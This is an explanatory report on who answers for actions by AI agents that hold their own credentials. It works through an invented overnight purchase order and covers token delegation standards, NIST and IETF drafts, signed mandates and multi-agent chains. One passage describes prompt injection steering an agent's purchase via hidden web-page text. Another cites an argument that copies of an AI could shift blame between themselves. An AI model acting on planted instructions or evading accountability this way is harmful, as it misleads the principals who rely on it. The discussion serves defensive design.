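# Who must answer for the actions of AI agents that hold their own credentials

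## What changes when an AI agent acts under its own credentials?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with tools such as a payment system, an email account or a company database. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most of these tools require a login, so the agent needs a credential, which may be a password, a cryptographic key or a token (a digital pass that a service accepts as proof of permission). Companies have long used credentials to trace a payment or an altered record to an employee, whom a manager can then ask about it. When the credential belongs to an agent, the trace leads to software, and the manager can no longer tell from the login who still has to explain the action.

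Agents with this kind of access are already common. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, and that they reached the 20-dollar monthly plan in December 2026. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half. The best recent workplace figures come from a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes tools for APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production, about four in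 ten respondents had not worked out how agents' credentials should work, and about a third of companies gave every agent its own identity. Postman's respondents probably lean towards firms with software teams, so agents calling APIs in production may well be less common in business at large.

### An order at 02:14

An invented case shows why responsibility can be hard to assign. Dana, a buyer at a pump manufacturer, lets an AI purchasing agent place orders of up to 20,000 euros, with approved suppliers only. The head of purchasing set the limit, and Marco in the IT department registered the agent. The agent delegates a supplier search to a sub-agent run by an outside vendor. The sub-agent uses an outdated supplier list. At 02:14 one morning, the purchasing agent orders parts for 14,200 euros from a supplier the company had removed from its approved list two days earlier. The parts fail inspection.

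The order went through because it was within the credential's scope, which is what a credential technically allows its holder to do. The amount was under the limit, and no technical setting blocked that supplier. But the order was outside the mandate, which is what the principal asked or permitted the agent to do, because Dana had permitted orders only from approved suppliers.

The work had also passed along a delegation chain, the sequence from a principal through one or more agents to the one that acts. The pump maker is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. The company that supplied the agent and the sub-agent's vendor are both providers.

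### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines what they may do. A banking app, for example, authenticates a customer by fingerprint and then authorises or refuses a particular transfer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), treats authorisation as the central question for any service that an agent contacts. The service must decide whether this agent may do this thing, for this party, at this moment. When an agent acts for a human user, authentication has to establish both that the software is the agent it appears to be and that the user meant to give it these particular permissions.

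Establishing what the user meant is harder. In older software, a person clicks a button or fills in a form, which leaves a fairly clear record of what they wanted. An agent may have only a typed request, a voice note, or a long forwarded email thread with a line of instruction on top. As South points out, the agent then has to work out from this material how far its authority extends. For a purchasing system to enforce Dana's "approved suppliers only", somebody must turn it into a rule that a machine can check and keep the list of approved suppliers up to date.

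Security practice has long had a principle for fitting scope to mandate, called least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task requires. But someone has to know in advance what the task requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions might not be fully predictable when it goes into service. Broad permissions that come with a job role remain a problem even for human staff, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post from the same project. Agents are unlikely to be an exception, so gaps between scope and mandate like the one in Dana's case are probably common.

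### Three ways in, and what each leaves behind

An agent can use a person's login, hold an account of its own, or carry a credential that names both itself and its principal. The choice affects the audit record, a lasting record of who did what, when, under whose authority and with what result.

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. NIST describes people handing their personal and work credentials to agents as a practice that has quickly become common, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords. This is impersonation, which means acting under another's identity so that nobody can tell the actor apart from that person. An agent that operates a web browser raises the same difficulty, since it clicks through the same pages as a human visitor. If Dana's agent had worked this way, the log would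 show that Dana ordered the parts at 02:14. Microsoft has added a field to the audit logs of Entra, its system for managing logins in organisations, that marks whether an identity belongs to an agent. The value for an ordinary user account is "notAgentic", and it would presumably be the same for an agent signed in with Dana's password. Every field in the record would be filled in, but the record would name the wrong actor. Sharing passwords also creates security risks.

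An agent with its own account has a machine identity, which is an identifier and matching credential that belong to software rather than a person. Microsoft offers these identities partly so that companies can distinguish what agents do from what their staff do. Administrators grant rights directly to the agent, which can then run in the background with no user signed in. It can even have a mailbox and a calendar where a system requires a user account. The pump maker's log would now correctly show that the purchasing agent placed the order, but Dana's name might not appear in the entry.

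To find a person, an investigator would have to check the register of agents. Microsoft separates an agent's owner, who handles its technical configuration, from its sponsor, who is accountable for it on the business side. Marco looks like an owner and the head of purchasing is a plausible sponsor, but neither of them asked for any parts that night. Microsoft says that when someone builds an agent in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, the system automatically records that person as the sponsor. That person may have no say over how colleagues later use the agent. Some agents exist only for minutes, so the register entry may be all that remains by the time anyone asks.

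A credential that names both the user and the agent makes delegation possible, meaning that the agent acts for the user under its own identity and both remain visible. South describes an access token that identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent that may exercise it, and argues that such arrangements should replace impersonation. The log would then show that the purchasing agent ordered the parts on Dana's behalf.

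That entry is the most useful of the three, but it may still omit the words "approved suppliers only", the sub-agent and its list, and the name of the head of purchasing, who decided that 20,000 euros was a safe limit. The practice is also less settled than the principle. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf and how to bind an agent's identity to a human one. A single agent may also alternate between working independently and acting for a user, so one night's work could leave both kinds of entry.

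### Who owes an answer

A person is answerable for an action when others can rightly ask that person to explain and justify it, and are owed a reply. A name in a log gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it does not make the named person answerable.

Writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble a dustbin full of good intentions. Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever the actor owes the account to, such as a manager, a customer, a regulator or a court. It need not be the actor's principal. If the supplier sued, a court could require an account of the purchase even though it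 never asked Dana to buy anything.

Account-giving usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what happened, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. Suppose the head of purchasing calls Dana in. Dana produces the order and the agent's instructions. The head of purchasing asks why an agent could place orders overnight with nobody looking, and whether Dana knew where the list of suppliers came from. The head of purchasing then decides whether the answers are good enough. A week later, the head of purchasing may have to go through the same stages as the actor, defending the limit to the finance director. Bovens observes that middle managers generally occupy both positions.

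Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of a penalty. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks that without possible consequences an account is only a non-committal supply of information, but he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish and can still be very effective. "Answerability" requires one party entitled to ask and another obliged to reply. Bovens connects the word with the forum's power to question, whereas *An Interactionist View of Accountability* connects it with the actor's duty to give reasons.

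Transparency and advance control, which companies often offer in place of accountability, both fail this test. Bovens argues that open information is a precondition for accountability but does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. By that standard, a flawless log of the 02:14 order would achieve little if nobody had the standing to question anyone about it. The 20,000-euro limit is also not accountability, because it restrained the agent before it acted, and accountability means having to give reasons for conduct afterwards.

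It is hard to see how the purchasing agent itself could be an actor in Bovens's sense. Bovens has individuals and organisations in mind, and his definition requires that an actor be open to consequences. The agent can generate text in reply to a question, but no reprimand, fine or dismissal can affect it as it would an employee or a firm. A machine identity therefore improves the record of what acted without supplying anyone the forum can hold to account.

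### Liability, blame and explainability

Answerability differs from legal liability, which concerns who must pay or bear a penalty under the law. The pump maker might have to pay the supplier 14,200 euros even though only Dana and her colleagues can explain the order. Dana may owe the head of purchasing an explanation even when no law is involved. Bovens counts courts as one of several types of forum, which also include auditors, professional bodies and elected representatives.

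Someone who must answer for an action has not necessarily done anything wrong, and a forum should assign blame only after hearing their account. Forums often judge favourably. Dana, for example, might give a full account and be cleared if it turned out that nobody had told the buyers about the struck-off supplier.

Technical explainability is a separate property of a system, the extent to which people can understand why its model produced a given output. Even if an engineer traced exactly how the model ranked one supplier above the rest, the head of purchasing would still not know why the company let the order go out unchecked.

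Explaining an action means saying why it happened, while justifying it means saying why it was right or permitted. In Dana's case, the sub-agent returned a supplier from an old list, the purchasing agent ordered from that supplier, and the amount was under the limit. This explains the order but doesn't justify it, and the order was not permitted. People at the pump maker can try to justify their earlier decisions to let the agent run overnight, to set the limit where it was, and to rely on an outside vendor's search. It is disputed whether good reasons for those decisions would be enough to answer for the order itself. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases, meaning that someone should be responsible for the outcome but no one fittingly can be.

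## How does a credential show on whose behalf an agent acts?

A token that names both Dana and her purchasing agent must come from a source the company's order system trusts, usually an authorisation server. This is the part of a login system that controls who gets access to what and issues tokens as proof. Many authorisation servers follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. For example, a scheduling app probably uses OAuth 2.0 to read a user's online calendar.

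### From Dana's sign-in to the order

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how companies can apply OAuth and related standards to AI agents. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

Suppose Dana connects the purchasing agent. The agent sends her browser to the pump maker's authorisation server, where she signs in without the agent seeing her password. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a login method that resists fake websites, such as a passkey (a cryptographic key stored on her phone or laptop). The server shows Dana what access the agent wants, and she approves it. The server then sends the agent a code.

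To get an access token, the agent must return the code to the server with proof of its own identity. The server issues the token only if both are valid. Dana's approval and the agent's proof are separate steps, so the server can identify both who gave permission and which software received it.

Dana is asleep when the agent places its order early on Thursday, so the agent needs a way to get tokens without her. The server can give the agent a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the agent trades for new short-lived access tokens. Dana approves the agent's access once, on Monday, and the agent can act on that approval for as long as the refresh token lasts.

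When the agent sends an order, it attaches an access token. The order system checks the authorisation server's signature, the expiry time, and whether the token covers this kind of request at this service. If the order system cannot read the token, it checks with the authorisation server what the token permits and whether the token is still active. The order system can also apply its own rules, such as a spending limit.

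In the simplest version of this arrangement, the token identifies Dana in a field called "sub", for subject, and the agent in a field called "client_id". Ordinary apps also have a "client_id", since it identifies the program that requested the token, so the field doesn't show that the program is an agent. If the order system logs only the subject, its record will name Dana but not the agent.

### Delegation and impersonation in the token standard

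*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues usually called RFC 8693, provides a more explicit way to mark delegation. It lets a program give one token to an authorisation server and receive another, often a narrower one for a specific service. Its examples involve ordinary web services, but the procedure works equally well for AI agents.

Every exchange request must include a subject token, which represents the party the program wants to act for. It may also include an actor token, which represents the party that will act. For the night-time order, the subject token would represent Dana and the actor token would represent the purchasing agent. The server can then issue a composite token that contains information about both parties.

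Without an actor token, the exchange can only produce a token for impersonation, which identifies Dana alone. This is still safer than giving the agent Dana's password because, as Jones and colleagues point out, the server can restrict the token to certain rights, a short period or a single use. The authorisation server may also have information showing that the agent is impersonating Dana, so an investigator might find the agent in that server's records but not in the order system's.

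RFC 8693 permits delegation but does not require it. The actor token is optional, and even when an agent supplies one, the server's settings determine whether the server returns a composite token. A company could follow the standard and still have order logs that show only Dana's name. An auditor who wants to know whether agents are distinguishable from staff should therefore examine some real tokens rather than rely on a supplier's assurance that its product supports the standard.

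The server must also check that this agent may act for Dana. One way is to include a "may_act" field in Dana's subject token that identifies a party eligible to act for her. When the purchasing agent requests an exchange, the server can compare that field with the identity in the actor token. If another agent had obtained Dana's token, the comparison would fail. A separate "act" field, in the token the server issues, records that delegation has taken place.

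Jones and colleagues warn that if a server lets programs exchange tokens without proving who they are, anyone who steals one token could trade it for others.

### The token for the 02:14 order

At 02:10 on Thursday, the agent exchanges a token representing Dana, along with its own credential, for one that the order system will accept. Leaving out the signature, the new token might contain the following:

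```
{
  "iss": "pumpmaker-login",
  "aud": "pumpmaker-orders",
  "nbf": 1795050600,
  "exp": 1795051200,
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://pumpmaker.example/purchasing-agent"
  },
  "client_id": "spiffe://pumpmaker.example/purchasing-agent",
  "scope": "orders.create max-eur-20000"
}
```

The "iss" line identifies the issuer, the pump maker's authorisation server. The order system uses this line to determine whose signature the token should carry. "Aud" stands for audience, the service that should accept the token. Any other service, such as the payroll system, should reject it.

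The two long numbers, "nbf" (not before) and "exp" (expires), are times in seconds since the start of 1970. In central European time they are 02:10 and 02:20, so a thief who copied this token would have at most ten minutes to use it.

The "sub" line identifies Dana as the person whose rights are being used. The "act" line below it identifies the purchasing agent as the party using them, which makes the token a record of delegation. The token covers only one step of delegation, from Dana to the purchasing agent, so the outside vendor's sub-agent does not appear. A token that covered a longer chain would need further actors nested inside "act".

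The "client_id" field identifies the program that requested the token. Here the purchasing agent requested it, so the same identifier appears twice. The two identifiers could differ if, say, a hosting platform requested tokens for the agents that run on it.

The last line, "scope", allows the agent to create orders of up to 20,000 euros. Each service defines what its own scope values mean, so "max-eur-20000" is a limit only if somebody has programmed the order system to enforce it.

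An agent's token can keep working after the permission behind it is withdrawn. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Dana had woken up and withdrawn her permission at 02:12, the agent's token could have kept working until 02:20, unless the company had built a way to pass the cancellation on. The token is therefore good evidence of Dana's permission at 02:10, but slightly weaker evidence that she still gave it at 02:14.

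### How the agent proves what it is

The "act" line is only as reliable as the agent's proof of its own identity. Many companies give agents a static API key, a fixed string of characters that a service accepts from whoever sends it. NIST points out that such keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. If Marco's team had given the purchasing agent a static key, anyone in the company who found it could have posed as the agent. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they don't identify the sender, tend to stay in use for a long time, and are awkward to replace.

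Kasselman and colleagues propose an alternative, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a conceptual model that a company could build from one product or several. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software such as a web server or an overnight batch job. Companies already have well-tested ways of identifying workloads, and Kasselman and colleagues see no need to invent new ones for programs that use a language model. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how their draft came about, likewise argues that the necessary standards exist but still have to be put together.

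AIMS is a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below. The identifier is at the bottom, followed by the credentials that prove it, the process for issuing them, authentication, authorisation, and monitoring. The model also includes the company's policies and its checks on whether the system complies with them.

Each agent must have exactly one identifier in a format from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group. The most established version of this format comes from an older framework, SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). The string beginning "spiffe" in the token above is an example. In it, "pumpmaker.example" is the trust domain, the area within which the identifier is unique, and the part after it identifies the agent.

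The identifier must stay the same for the lifetime of the workload identity, so that entries in different logs can be matched. But the pump maker could presumably switch the agent to a new language model, or rewrite its instructions, without changing the identifier. Two orders under the same identifier might then come from software that behaves quite differently.

An identifier is only a name that anyone can type, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and other systems check the signature with a matching public key. Before issuing the credential, the company's identity system can examine the agent's software, its configuration and the machine it runs on. Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of checks to each company but suggest that riskier uses may call for several. The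 credential should expire soon and renew automatically, so that a stolen copy soon stops working.

The agent can also sign a proof for each request. The proof includes the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, which makes an intercepted copy hard to reuse. Access tokens often lack this protection. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, and the token in Dana's case would be a bearer token unless the company had bound it to the agent's key. NIST recommends considering methods that bind tokens to keys, such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession.

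Kasselman and colleagues also insist that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. In their design, the model suggests what to do next, and the ordinary program code around it contacts the outside service. The model therefore cannot be tricked into revealing a key through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. But prompt injection can still lead the model to choose a bad purchase. A hidden instruction on a supplier's web page might steer the model towards that supplier, and the surrounding code would then send the order with valid credentials.

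For sensitive requests, the authorisation server can ask the user directly, such as through a phone notification. Kasselman and colleagues consider a click on "approve" in the agent's own window insufficient. The agent has to turn the click into an approval that the authorisation server grants and other systems can verify. Otherwise, if Dana later disputed an order, the only evidence of her consent would come from the software whose conduct was in question. They concede that the existing protocol for such requests fits poorly when confirmation is needed mid-task. People who are asked frequently are also tempted to approve without reading.

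All of this is still a draft. The July 2026 version was an individual proposal from people at Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. By 9 September, the WIMSE working group had adopted it and a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it, according to the IETF's status page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption makes the text the group's shared work, but the IETF has not approved it as a standard, and the details may change.

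Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, nevertheless adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, would give every agent an identifier that the platform can never reassign. This rule is sensible because a reused identifier could lead someone investigating an old order to attribute one agent's purchases to another.

### Tying an action to a human decision

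With a key-bound credential, the pump maker can show fairly convincingly that its purchasing agent sent the order. It is less clear whether the company can show that a human authorised it. In NIST's concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to ensure "non-repudiation for agent actions and binding back to human authorization". Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny what it did, such as a handwritten signature on a contract. Booth and colleagues also asked how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and convey the intent behind it.

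The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In an August post based partly on those comments, NIST concluded that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It found that companies and the makers of identity products agreed on this. It also said that agents that run commands with a user's own authorisation undermine non-repudiation, which is a serious problem in areas like payments and health records.

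Respondents to a separate NIST request on agent security took a similar position. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare among those that favour unique, verifiable identities for agents. It also reports a consensus that NIST's current digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity services and stand to gain from the advice, although hardly anyone seems to argue for shared passwords instead.

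In September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. A second post in the agent series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has also released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". A project to demonstrate the technology was still at the planning stage in November.

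That project will begin with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later phase. The pump maker's purchasing agent fits the first phase well, but the outside vendor's sub-agent may not. Consumer agents are harder still, because an online shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent.

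### What the valid token proves about this order

At 02:14, all of the order system's checks pass. The signature is genuine, the token has six minutes left, and the amount, 14,200 euros, is under the limit.

If the authorisation server and the agent's key were both secure, the head of purchasing can be confident from this that somebody signed in as Dana and gave this agent access on Monday, and that the agent's software sent the order on Thursday with permission to place orders of this size. Dana could not credibly deny having connected the agent, but she could truthfully say she never approved this supplier. Nothing in the token would show otherwise, because she gave permission for a kind of action three days before the agent chose a specific one.

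A reader commenting on NIST's August post pointed out that an agent can switch tools, hand work to another agent or find a different path to its goal after it receives permission. A company may know every identity involved and hold a valid authorisation for every step, yet no longer know whether the work stays within the authority it originally granted.

NIST mentions an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows finer and more flexible permissions than a fixed scope value. The pump maker could have used it to require that the supplier be on the approved list, and programmed the order system to check the current list before accepting an order. That would have stopped the purchase, so in this respect Dana's case was an ordinary failure that the company could have prevented with existing technology.

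Transaction tokens narrow the permission differently. Kasselman and colleagues describe them as short-lived tokens tied to one transaction and its details, such as the amount. An attacker who intercepted one could not use it to raise the price or place a second order. But the details come from the request, so if the agent asks for parts from the wrong supplier, the token protects that order from tampering without detecting the mistake.

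Neither method specifies how Dana's words become permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a user gives an agent its "mission". They expect a planning step to translate the mission into permissions before the agent requests access, but that step is outside the scope of their draft. Every safeguard in AIMS therefore takes effect after the instruction has been interpreted, possibly by the agent itself. "Approved suppliers only" is fairly easy to translate, but "Don't order more than we'll need this quarter" would be much harder, and a careful buyer follows many rules of this second kind without writing them down.

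### Signing what the user wanted

Some groups want the human's instruction to be part of the evidence of whom an agent acts for. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes comments in which two industry coalitions called for a clear distinction between what a human intended and what an agent did. They warned that without it, trust in purchases by agents would erode, especially when the stakes are high.

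The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, is an attempt to record that distinction. It records the user's instructions in signed documents, which Google calls mandates. The signature lets a merchant or bank check later that the user agreed to the document and that nobody has altered it.

In Google's original design, the type of document depends on whether the user is there to approve the purchase. If so, the merchant commits to the contents and price of the basket, and the user approves that exact purchase in a cart mandate. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It describes the purchase in ordinary language, can list the permitted merchants and products, and has an expiry date. The payment network also receives a payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

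A cart mandate is strong evidence. If Dana had signed one for this order, she could hardly claim that she hadn't approved the supplier, though she might still say that she hadn't known about the change to the list. But she would have had to be awake at 02:14 to sign it, and she was using an agent partly to avoid that.

An intent mandate suits the overnight order better but proves less. Suppose Dana had signed one on Monday that named the approved suppliers, and the company removed the supplier from its list on Tuesday. On Thursday the agent would still have held a valid, signed mandate permitting an order from that supplier, even though Dana meant to allow only suppliers approved at the time of the order. The company could avoid this by having the mandate refer to the current list, but the evidence would then again depend on somebody keeping that list up to date and on the agent consulting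 the right copy.

In Google's design, the agent drafts the ordinary-language description and the user confirms it, so the description can misstate what the user wants. If the agent misunderstood Dana and she signed in a hurry, the document would be authentic evidence of an instruction she never meant to give. It would still help an investigator more than a token alone, because the investigator could compare the description with the order and ask Dana about it.

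A signed mandate still doesn't show why the agent made its choice. Suppose the supplier had been on the approved list but had charged twice the usual price. The token would be valid and the order would fall within Dana's signed instructions, but the head of purchasing would still want to know why the company had paid double.

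## What is left of that link when agents delegate to other agents?

The supplier search adds a second step of delegation to Dana's case. Suppose the vendor's sub-agent has to read specifications in the pump maker's parts database to find suitable suppliers. The purchasing agent sends it a token, and the sub-agent exchanges that token for one the parts database accepts. Leaving out the times and the signature, the new token might contain the following:

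```
{
  "iss": "pumpmaker-login",
  "aud": "pumpmaker-parts",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://searchvendor.example/supplier-search",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://pumpmaker.example/purchasing-agent"
    }
  },
  "scope": "parts.read"
}
```

The "sub" line near the top still identifies Dana. The outer "act" identifies the sub-agent, which is using the token now, and the inner "act" identifies the purchasing agent, which acted before it. If the sub-agent delegated to another agent, that agent would take the outer position and the other two would move one level inwards. The most deeply nested actor is therefore always the earliest, and an investigator can trace the database query back to Dana.

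### Why the history is weaker evidence

Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". The parts database must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. RFC 8693 also leaves signing to each organisation and does not require a separate signature for each step. The history is therefore weaker evidence than the identity of the current actor, because relying on the history means trusting whichever server issued the latest token.

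Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 provides a format for a chain of actors but no common rules for extending, preserving or checking the chain over several exchanges. So the pump maker and the vendor could both follow the standard and still keep incompatible histories.

Another gap would remain even with better signatures. The sub-agent appears in the token for the parts database but not in the token for the 02:14 order, because the purchasing agent placed that order after the sub-agent had returned a supplier's name. Dana's authority passed through the purchasing agent to the sub-agent, but the mistake came back from the sub-agent to the purchasing agent. An investigator who started from the order would need some other record to find the sub-agent.

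### Signing each step

Prasad and colleagues propose giving each workflow a fixed identifier that every later token carries. In the "declared" versions of their scheme, the chain still depends on the authorization server's assertions. In the "verified" versions, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a cryptographic summary that is updated with each proof. The proofs stay with the authorization server, so an auditor can check them later only if the company running the server has kept them.

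*OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) puts the proofs in the token instead. Each agent signs a statement that identifies itself, the party it acts for, and the service where the new token may be used. The parts database could then check every step directly, but the token would grow with each step, and the database would need a trusted source of keys for every agent involved. McGuinness concedes that this is "a different burden, not a smaller one", since agents usually outnumber the servers that issue tokens. For agents without signing keys, a companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), relies on signatures from the servers that added each step.

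McGuinness describes the proofs as evidence of participation and consent, and they don't cover individual actions. A full set would show that the sub-agent took part and agreed to use a token at the parts database, but not what the purchasing agent had asked for or whether the supplier list was up to date.

The workflow identifier in Prasad and colleagues' scheme would help more with the bad order. If the search and the order belonged to one workflow, both tokens would carry the same identifier, and an investigator could use it to get from one to the other. Their draft also lets the recipient of a task sign an optional acknowledgement that it "accepted responsibility for a specific inbound hop". This may be the most useful part for the pump maker, because the vendor's sub-agent would leave signed evidence of having taken on the search even if it never contacted another service. "Responsibility"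 here means only that the software accepted the task. The draft also has no way to record how separate branches of a workflow rejoin, so the tokens would not show that the search result led to the order.

### Passing on less authority each time

*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate "delegation_chain" field with a record for every handover between agents. Each record identifies both agents and gives the time. It can also include the rules that bind the receiving agent and a short description such as "Check inventory for item 123". The authorization server must sign the record, and the paper recommends that the delegating agent sign it too.

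Their worked example goes back to the user's consent. The user approved the text "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", and a note in the token records that the system took this to include inventory operations. An investigator could read the note and ask whether that interpretation was fair. This gets closer to Dana's mandate than a list of actors does, although software writes the note.

Liu and colleagues also require that an agent never pass on more authority than it has. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds the same rule into a token that agents can extend without going back to a central server. Each delegating agent adds a signed block stating the purpose of the delegation and any tighter limits, and verification fails if a block widens the permissions. The agent that finishes the work can add a block with a digital fingerprint of the result and the cost. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.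 Prakash found that checking a token with five steps took less than a millisecond, and that the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds in a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, less than 0.1% of the total time.

The rule limits how much damage a sub-agent can do, but it can't recover a condition that the first token left out. Let S₀ be the set of actions Dana's token allows, and S₁ and S₂ the sets that later agents receive. The rule guarantees that

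S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂,

so each set contains the next. It does not guarantee that any of them lies within M, the set of actions Dana actually wanted. "Approved suppliers only" was part of M but never part of S₀, so a check that compares S₁ with S₀ cannot detect its absence. Nor does a narrow permission prevent bad advice. The sub-agent could only read a parts database, it stayed within that limit, and it still supplied the name that led to the bad order.

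### Carrying the same details through a transaction

Transaction tokens, which tie a permission to one transaction, can also link the records of several systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a design in which a single service within the company issues each token and adds the user, the purpose and a unique transaction number to details such as the amount. Every system that handles the request must pass the token on unchanged. If the pump maker's order system contacted its stock and accounting systems at 02:14, all three logs could show the same transaction number and amount.

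The token is valid only within one trust domain, here the pump maker's own systems. The vendor's systems would have to reject it, so the token would not cover the part of the chain that went wrong. It also identifies only the system that requested it, not the systems that later handled it.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the missing agents. The user and the original agent stay fixed, while the token also shows which agent is acting now and how many agents have handled the task. The scope can only shrink. But this design needs a replacement token at each agent, which has yet to be reconciled with the instruction in the July 2026 version of the main draft to pass the token on unchanged.

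The nested "act" field is the only one of these methods that is part of an approved standard. Transaction tokens are the furthest along of the rest, and *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports a working open-source implementation. Most of the others are individual proposals, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

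| Proposal | Who signs the steps | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nested "act" (Jones and colleagues) | No signature required for each step | Published IETF standard |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Each agent, in the "verified" versions | Individual draft; the June version expires on 17 December |
| Hop proofs (McGuinness) | Each agent | Individual draft; the July version expires on 5 January 2027 |
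| Delegation-chain field (Liu and colleagues) | The authorization server, preferably with the delegating agent | Individual draft; the March version expired on 18 September |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | One service signs once for the whole transaction | Working-group draft, due to go to the IETF's approving body in December |
| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | The same service, again at each agent | Individual draft; the May version expired on 23 November |
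| AIP (Prakash) | Each delegating agent | Research prototype in Python and Rust |

### What an identifier names

Even if every signature in the chain is valid, the chain leads only to a list of identifiers, and it may be unclear what each one refers to. Suppose the vendor ran forty copies of its sub-agent that night, all under the identifier "supplier-search". An investigator would know which program gave the bad advice, but not which copy, or whether the other copies had the same outdated list.

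The vendor could give each running copy its own identifier. The investigator could then single out the right copy, but it may have run for only twenty seconds and no longer exist. If every copy started from a shared memory in which an earlier copy had saved the supplier list weeks before, it would be most useful to identify the line of copies that shared this memory, because the error persisted there. Such a line can also split if two copies later save different things.

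Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for agents. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity sorts agents into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize and reward the agents themselves.

Arbel and colleagues begin their case for thick identity with the limits of holding only humans liable. The responsible person may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a careful user can't watch every decision, since the point of using an agent is to avoid doing so. They compare this with a legal system that could punish Walmart, but not the employee, for a murder the employee committed. Walmart might have been unable to prevent the murder, but the employee could have chosen not to commit it.

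They then argue that capable agents would respond to legal penalties, because an agent that pursues goals adjusts to costs and obstacles, including fines. It doesn't have to be conscious or feel fear to do this. But a penalty has to reach whatever has the goal. In their example, the law always blames Anna for what her identical twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, either can take the blame while the other carries on. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair of twins, and Arbel and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably tell which by looking inside the model.

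### A company run by agents

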